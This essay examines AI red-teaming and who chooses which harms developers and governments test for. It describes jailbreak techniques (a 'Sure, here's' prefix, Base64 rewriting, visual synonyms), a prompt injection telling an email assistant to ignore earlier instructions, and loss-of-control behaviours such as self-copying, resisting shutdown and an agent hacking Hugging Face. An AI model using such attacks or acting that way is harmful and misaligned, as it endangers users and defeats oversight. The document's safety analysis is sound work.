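# Red-teaming as a safety practice: who decides which harms count, how fixes change models, and who answers for the results

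## What red-teaming an AI model involves

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary, or as a user who might provoke harm, to find failures. With a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, testers mostly type requests, read the answers and revise the requests until the model produces something it should not, such as usable instructions for making a poison. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes the aim as finding the ways a system fails to work as intended and then finding fixes. The companies that train models (developers) red-team them before release, and government institutes and outside researchers do it too.

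### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue. After the attacks of September 2001 the Defense Department set up formal red team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. These teams usually attacked a plan or a belief.

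Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. The practice is now mature in that field. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes people with offensive hacking skills who try to gain unauthorized access to a specific target. Their success is rarely a matter of opinion, since it depends on facts such as whether they read a file they had no permission to read.

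OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", and its examples of flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs. These are very different from the unauthorized access a hacker seeks. An answer about drug doses or a joke about an ethnic group is a flaw only if somebody judges it harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful. The word "attack" has also broadened. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to malicious behaviour and sometimes to any stress test, including tests for bias or factual errors where no one means harm.

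Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, give some idea of how far the field has moved onto contested ground. They sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each one studied. In 69 papers the risk was "dissentive", their word for harms that people may define or weigh differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt with "consentive" risks, where they expect agreement, such as leaks of private data; 14 covered both and 2 neither. The line is itself open to dispute. They count insecure computer code as unacceptable in any situation, yet a teacher of computer security might ask for exactly that. (They do say that the two types are the ends of a spectrum.)

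### What there is to attack, and to fix

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a racist rant or a recipe for a nerve agent, because nothing has yet trained it to answer some requests and decline others.

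Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, including some refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the first model towards answers that score well. After this the model tends to decline certain requests, but much of what it learned in the first stage is still there. Post-training changes the odds of different answers across all sorts of requests, so a repair aimed at one fault can alter behaviour elsewhere.

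The developer then builds a product around the model. It writes standing instructions, which the user normally doesn't see, to set the model's role. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate models that check the user's request, the answer, or both, and can block either. Staff may monitor accounts for abuse and limit who gets access to what. A deployer, a company that builds its own service on someone else's model, may add to these measures or leave some out.

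A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a transformation that turns a harmful request into a new request, for instance by adding an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or by rewriting the request in Base64, a code that represents text as letters, digits and symbols. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then looks at the original request and the system's response, and scores the attack 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attack success rate is the share of 1s.

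What testers learn depends on which parts of this stack they can access. Those working on the bare model can see what post-training achieved. Those using the public product see the combined effect of all the layers and often can't tell which one stopped an attack. Developers can make fixes in any layer, but the remedy proposed in the work that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024 was usually more fine-tuning or RLHF. Monitoring inputs and outputs, or deciding not to deploy the model for some purpose, came up rarely or never.

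### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which anyone can run in the same way on every model. A red-teamer instead uses each of the model's answers to shape the next attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about a system's weaknesses, but that developers and researchers now often use it to produce success rates, which they compare across models as if they were benchmark scores. They object that these rates often come from tests with different harms, judges or numbers of tries.

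Red-teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines a penetration test as a test in which authorized evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. It defines red-teaming more broadly, as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose results help improve defences. In practice, a penetration test of an AI company can end with a stolen customer database even if the model produced no harmful text.

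An audit checks a system or an organisation against criteria set beforehand and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems right, because engineers have more reason to show weak points to a colleague than to an inspector.

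Red-teaming may be manual or automated, though people still decide what an automated system should look for. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) divides automated red-teaming into an attack model, a target model and a judge model. OpenAI recently trained one such system, GPT-Red, to attack its own models because, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), existing approaches to red-teaming did not scale. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes how the system repeatedly sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts, discarding attacks that fail and pursuing those that work further.

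Testers may be internal (the developer's own staff) or external (hired specialists, crowdworkers, government institutes, or uninvited researchers). Feffer and colleagues note that internal teams may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest. External teams may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to make it happen.

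### Who decides what

Singh and colleagues found that most red-teaming exercises on generative AI have four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test future models. Each step involves choices that are easy to miss, and more follow after testing ends. These choices appear below in order, with the people who usually make them.

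| Step | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the harms | Which failures to look for and which to leave out | The developer's safety and policy staff, under some pressure from law and public opinion |
| Choose the testers | Who attacks, with what access and for how long | The developer; government institutes negotiate their own terms |
| Judge the outputs | What counts as a failure, and how bad it is | The developer's policy writers set the rule; testers, contractors or a judge model apply it |
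| Fix | Whether to retrain, filter, restrict access, delay or accept the risk | The developer's research and product managers; a deployer for its own service |
| Check the fix | Which other behaviours to test again | Usually the same developer |
| Report | Whom to tell, and how much | The developer, and outside testers as far as their terms allow |
| Answer for the result | Who bears the consequences of a bad decision | Regulators and courts where the law reaches; elsewhere customers and the press |

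The developer appears in nearly every row. CSET notes that this makes red-teaming partly subjective, because a company that organises an exercise is predicting what effects its model will have on the world, and those predictions shape its choice of testers, the scenarios they work through and the decisions that follow. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step. The threat model, the assumption about who could cause which harm and how, has to fit the question being tested. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential files, which shows little about whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user.

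### What a clean result proves

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. One harmful answer proves that the model can give it, but even a thousand harmless answers are much weaker evidence that the model is safe. This is because the number of possible requests has no practical limit, the same request can get different answers on different tries, and both the model and its filters change after the test. Many people still hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. If no attempt produces a harmful answer, statistics can give an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the kinds of attempts the team made.

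The instructions given to a red team can affect how often its attacks succeed against the same model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the written instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three types of harm, each at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. They gave every set to the same attacking model and aimed the attacks at five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Of 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions covered physical harm broadly, and 5.3% of the time when they focused on loss of life, with an emphasis on step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin. A team with only the ricin instructions would have reported a success rate less than half as high as a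 team with only the broad ones.

Across the experiment, switching to a different type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. These numbers come from simulated testers and a single judge model, so they may not apply to human testers. The main patterns held when the experimenters repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model, first as attacker and then as target. They conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms that testers were not instructed to look for.

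### The charge of "security theater"

Criticism of red-teaming still usually starts from the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. They examined 104 papers and six exercises with public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. They found no shared definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting it. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, though two of the reports mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one released a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and the reports often gave too little detail about the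 repairs for an outsider to tell whether they had worked.

"Security theater" refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues make this accusation against those who offer red-teaming to regulators as an answer to every possible risk, but they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. Their evidence supports this accusation but not a stronger one, because they could see only what companies chose to publish, and a developer that finds a fault, fixes it and releases the model may have acted properly.

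Their remedy is a set of questions for each phase of an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, what safeguards it has, what the threat model is, why they are prioritising this vulnerability, how much risk they would accept, and what blind spots the team may have. The questions during the exercise cover time, computing power, instructions, access and methods. Those for afterwards cover who will see the report, what the exercise cost, who is in charge of the fix and how anyone will know that it works. Readers can also check which of these questions a published report leaves unanswered.

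The survey itself provides part of a good reply to the demand for standards. A standard test covers what its designers foresaw. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and vague instructions avoid steering testers towards the organisers' own worries. Majumdar and colleagues go further. They see red-teaming as critical thinking about a whole project, including whether it needs AI at all, and think it loses most of its value when it is limited to finding bad outputs from a finished model.

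The 2026 experiment only modestly supports the case for open-ended instructions. Across all targets, the broadest instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the middle level of detail and 17.3% for the most specific. For psychological harm, though, the most specific instructions did best. Open-ended instructions help a team find more in some cases and less in others, and the team won't know in advance which to expect.

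Testers can improvise every attack and still keep a strict record of what they were looking for, what they tried and what they found. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should contain the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testing brought out, and information that someone could use to reduce those harms. Reports remain inconsistent, which Ji and Shea-Blymyer attribute to how qualitative and context-dependent the work is.

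## How developers choose the harms to test for

At the large developers, a red team's threat model usually starts with the company's own staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI staff consider early test results that suggest where a new model has become more capable, areas where content policy has caused trouble before, the context of the release, and the uses they expect. They then write threat models, in which they should ideally answer the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" From these they draw up a list of areas to test, with some questions for each, and the list influences which experts the company invites.

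If early tests show that a model has become good at planning laboratory work, one threat model might be that a person with little training uses it to make a dangerous pathogen. The test area would then be natural science, and biologists would test whether the model changes the time, money or expertise that such a project requires. Priorities also depend on the product. For GPT-4, a language model, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. Misleading images and biased depictions mattered more for DALL-E 3, which makes pictures.

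Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they know how the model was developed and see the early results first. Outside testers can then refine the areas to be tested or add new ones. This division of labour is sensible, but the first list will lean towards problems the company has had before and uses it hopes for, and the company then picks outside experts to fit that list. If nobody inside the company has thought of a harm, it will be found only if a tester goes beyond the assigned subject.

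Red-teamers sometimes find harms they weren't looking for. During tests of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, they found that it occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test that detects departures from the preset voices. After a red-teaming campaign, staff work out which findings existing policies cover. For the rest, they must write a new policy or change what they want the model to do, so part of the next model's list of harms comes from unexpected findings about the last one.

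### Working back from the damage

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise teams to start from the damage a system could do in the real world and work backwards to the ways someone might cause it. A team that starts from a favourite attack may well get it to work but then struggle to explain why it matters.

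To narrow the list, they consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read Base64 doesn't need testing with instructions hidden in Base64, and it may know too little about weapons to need testing for those either. The place of use can matter more than the model's abilities. The same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. (A deployer will often know this part better than the developer does.)

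Each of their threat models has five parts: a system, an actor, the techniques used, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises email, and the actor a scammer who sends a message containing a hidden order to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The weakness is that language models are bad at distinguishing their instructions from the text they are processing, and the impact might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

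The actor may also be someone who means no harm. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a loved one or who talked of hurting themselves. In another exercise, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They note that most safety research assumes an attacker. Testing only for jailbreaks would miss the cases in both exercises.

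### Harms that can stop a release

The items on these lists carry very different weight. A few have written thresholds, and a model that crosses one can't go out until the developer has done something about it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserves this treatment for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk meets five criteria:

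- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the severity just described.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The damage is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories passed, each with two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
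| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what tools from 2021 offer, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
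| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

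Loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction, belongs partly to this tier. OpenAI has set thresholds for self-improvement, but it lists a model copying itself, resisting shutdown and undermining its own safeguards only as "Research Categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

OpenAI handles everything else, including hate speech, biased hiring advice and sexual images, through usage policies, content filters and the Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. A finding in this lower tier can still delay a product. Testers of DALL-E 2 got around the ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. In response, OpenAI chose to strengthen its defences before release, although no numbered threshold required it to.

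In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company attached stronger safeguards to the model's release rather than cancelling it. A threshold of this kind blocks a release only until the company decides that its own conditions for release have been met.

In the weeks before, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. This exposed a gap in the framework, whose duties for High models apply mostly at deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its training and conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, models had to pass a safety review before moving from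 research to internal use and again before public release, and that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outsiders can't easily tell who at OpenAI now assesses catastrophic risks. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

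Other large developers have drawn up similar lists, with minor differences. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and AI research, while the company kept cyberattacks under review without a formal threshold. The companies agree most about pathogens and much less about persuasion.

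### The case of persuasion

Under the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI rated models in several risk categories, before and after safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the company had also said that it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Persuasion was one of the categories, so under the written policy a model could fail for being too persuasive. The Critical threshold for persuasion was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

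In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, such as covert influence operations.

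This brief explanation does not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity and speed are more likely than measurability, since experimenters can count how many people change their minds. Propaganda works slowly and through many people's own decisions, so it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to it or claim that the damage is immediate.

Fortune found safety experts divided over the new framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. He agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem, but argues that OpenAI still has to do its part, and he cites the old Critical threshold to show what is at stake.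 He would have accepted less than full tracking, but notes that persuasion didn't even become a Research Category. He adds that including it in the first version had set OpenAI apart from its competitors.

When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it gave up a level of persuasiveness, stated in advance, at which it would have to act, but it could still test for persuasion. In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues included persuasiveness among the areas a red team might cover, with questions about emotional attachment as well as argument. Microsoft has gone further and built a working demonstration of an automated scam. Its testers assured a model that nobody would be harmed, gave it a set of persuasion tactics, and connected it to speech-recognition and text-to-speech software. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't measure how many people would fall for the scam.

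The Model Spec is a weaker substitute for such a level because it describes intended behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", a risk closely related to persuasion, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. OpenAI maintains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so it now works with two lists of serious risks, and only the one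 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes manipulation.

The wording of the definitions probably explains most of this. A framework text on the website of METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the same four categories and covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to "society at large". Manipulation fits that description easily but fits poorly into a definition based on deaths, injuries and dollars.

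### Weighing a rare disaster against a common harm

Choosing which harms to test for involves comparing rare, severe harms with common, minor ones. In an invented example, harm A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing 100,000 units of damage, so its expected damage is 100 units a year. Harm B happens 50,000 times a year and does 0.01 units of damage each time, or 500 units a year, which makes it the bigger problem. But A is the bigger problem if its yearly chance is really above 1 in 200. At 1 in 100, for example, its expected damage is 1,000 units a year.

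Red-teaming can't show whether the probability of A is above or below 1 in 200. For A to happen, somebody has to want to cause it, get help from the model that they couldn't get elsewhere, and carry out the plan without being caught. The red team tests only whether the model gives the help. If it does, the estimate for A should go up, but the initial estimate has to come from people who study terrorism or crime, and they have few cases to work from.

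The units are no more certain, because no experiment can determine how many insulting answers are as bad as one death. If each incident of B counts as 0.002 units instead of 0.01, B's total falls to 100, the same as A's at the original odds.

To decide how to spend their time, testers need to know how much harm their work would prevent, as well as the total harm expected from each risk. Suppose that, at odds of 1 in 100, A has an expected harm of 1,000 units, compared with 500 for B. If a month of work could remove a tenth of the risk from A or half of the harm from B, it would prevent 100 units of expected harm if spent on A and 250 if spent on B.

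OpenAI puts rare catastrophes first, at least when it decides what can delay a release. It says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It also argues that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened, where past experience offers little guidance. Irreversibility is another reason to put catastrophes first, because a developer can retrain a model that keeps drawing secretaries as women but can't recall a pathogen.

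People who would test for common harms first can object that the probabilities in this argument are guesses, and that the company making the guesses also sets the threshold. If a chatbot contributed to a few hundred deaths a year, that would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below that threshold, which is a fair reply, but the public has no comparable thresholds for checking that work.

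Bullwinkel and colleagues provide much of the support for prioritizing everyday harms over catastrophic ones, though they don't argue that catastrophes matter less. They describe harms such as bias and offensive content as pervasive, and they encounter these harms more often as companies build models into more products. Such harms already affect people who were only trying to use the product, and a company can learn from actual incidents.

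Those who would put catastrophic harms first can reply that a frequent harm may still be small, and that the figures for common harms are less reliable than they look. Bullwinkel and colleagues largely concede the second point. They write that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers often don't know how likely it is to do so again, why it happened, or which other prompts would have the same effect, and that people disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

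Work on catastrophic harms and work on common harms compete for managers' attention before a launch. They compete less for testers, since a virologist and an expert on teenage distress can work in the same week. People who worry about common harms have a stronger complaint, which is that a bad result on a catastrophic harm triggers a written duty, while a bad result on a common harm leads to a discussion.

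### Whose judgement goes into the list

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) object to how privately AI companies decide what counts as a harm. The first red teams started work before designers had settled what to look for, so the teams made up their own lists of harms. AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they seldom say how they decide what is harmful or whether their staff are the right people to judge it.

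Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research division, compare this with the early years of social media. Platforms also relied on their own engineers at first, and one early rule for moderators was "Feel bad? Take it down". The engineers readily recognised some harms but missed others, and they often underestimated what women, ethnic minorities and sexual minorities faced online. The categories that red teams now use, such as hate speech, self-harm and terrorism, closely resemble the ones moderators used. The essay draws on the history of moderation, and its writers say it rests on no particular empirical study or inside information. It gives good reason to expect that AI companies' lists miss some harms, but it doesn't show which ones.

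Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) offer better evidence of how people inside organisations argue over harm in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China who carry out red-teaming or work closely with it, five of them university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and Chinese regulation shapes some of what they described, so the details may not apply to a company like OpenAI.

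Much of the conflict came from timing. In 11 of the interviews, red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and in four it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's team attacked a weather forecasting system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers had at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, because they wanted the defenders, or "blue team", to win. The flaw was in the system's design, and the defenders could not fix it. Another tester described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

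Some teams had hardly any say in which harms counted. A tester of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Staff at a social media company divided up a similar list and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an online shop said her company put shareholders first and would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

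When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was supposed to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One tester named people who are easily taken in by false information, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of her own platform. The few who had looked at actual users tended to widen the list of harms. One company surveyed elderly people and found that a single false weather or disaster alert could permanently destroy their trust in the technology. At a company that makes teaching software for schoolchildren, the product manager's team called misleading answers "not good" rather than "harmful", which let it test for faults that a stricter definition of harm would have left out.

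## How governments, lawsuits and public pressure change the list

Developers draw up their lists of harms under outside pressure, and since early 2025 some of that pressure has favored removing harms and some has favored keeping or adding them. The British and American governments moved to take bias and misinformation out of their own testing or guidance. Over roughly the same period, lawsuits about suicides and an outcry over fake sexual images made it harder for companies to neglect harms to ordinary people.

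### What the two governments dropped

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

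Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new remit matched what the public expected of such a body. The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle also raised the risk of losing control of AI, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves.

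Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the change risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. In his letter, Kyle partly addresses this concern by assigning bias to other programmes in the same department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination. But he doesn't say that any of them will test new models before release.

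Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying it had focused on security from the start. If he is right, the testing changed less than the announcement suggests, although his account fits poorly with Sunak's. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw the partnership between Hogarth's institute and the defence ministry's science laboratory as a worrying sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks.

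The United States made a similar change in June 2025. Its AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. In 2024, NIST had announced agreements with developers to evaluate models "across a range of risk areas". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in U.S. adversaries' AI systems.

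The word "demonstrable" favours harms with an obvious test. An evaluator can show in an afternoon that a model wrote a program that breaks into a server. Showing that a model gives worse career advice to women takes many comparisons and an argument about what counts as worse. Showing that anyone lost a job because of the advice takes even longer.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language about the new centre "somewhat contradictory", because he promised to hold AI systems to national security standards while no longer limiting innovators by those standards. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement published by MacKenzie, is more favourable and describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description is fair for weapons and hacking.

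### Misinformation out, political slant in

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to decide which risks to look for. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the administration reasoned that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy should not interfere with free speech. It also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

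The same passage added tests to the plan, under which federal agencies should contract only with developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias", and CAISI should examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. To carry out either instruction, someone has to decide which answers are true and which are slanted, just as a tester looking for misinformation does. So the administration kept a contested harm on the list but changed whose errors testers should look for.

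The practical effect has been slow to arrive. In August 2026 a notice above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. The 2023 text also asks organisations to manage "harmful biases", a phrase that the instruction doesn't mention, so bias may survive the edit in some form. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warned that deployers who rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the deleted risks. It added that the administration may be unable to free companies from state and foreign rules. (The European Union, for one, has a list of risks in law.)

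### Testing under the 2026 agreements

Neither institute's agreements oblige a company to hand over a model. The institutes test for a harm only if the government wants to study it and the developer cooperates.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model could do if someone later found a jailbreak or stole it. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

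Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute at about the same time. AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research on dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards, as the institute's new name would suggest. It also lists research on how chatbots interact with users "in sensitive contexts", under the heading of societal resilience, so the institute's remit is evidently broader than the word "security" implies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in nearly the same terms.

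Companies have a good reason to want governments to test their models for weapons risks. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says such tests need expertise found only in government testing institutions and the agencies they work with. A company can't easily hire someone who knows which details of a nerve agent are secret. Testing for bias requires no classified knowledge, so a company can do it without government help and has less reason to invite a government in.

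By October 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists the same three examples of demonstrable risks.

### Who may see an American model first

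The British institute's work depends on American permission. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

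Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

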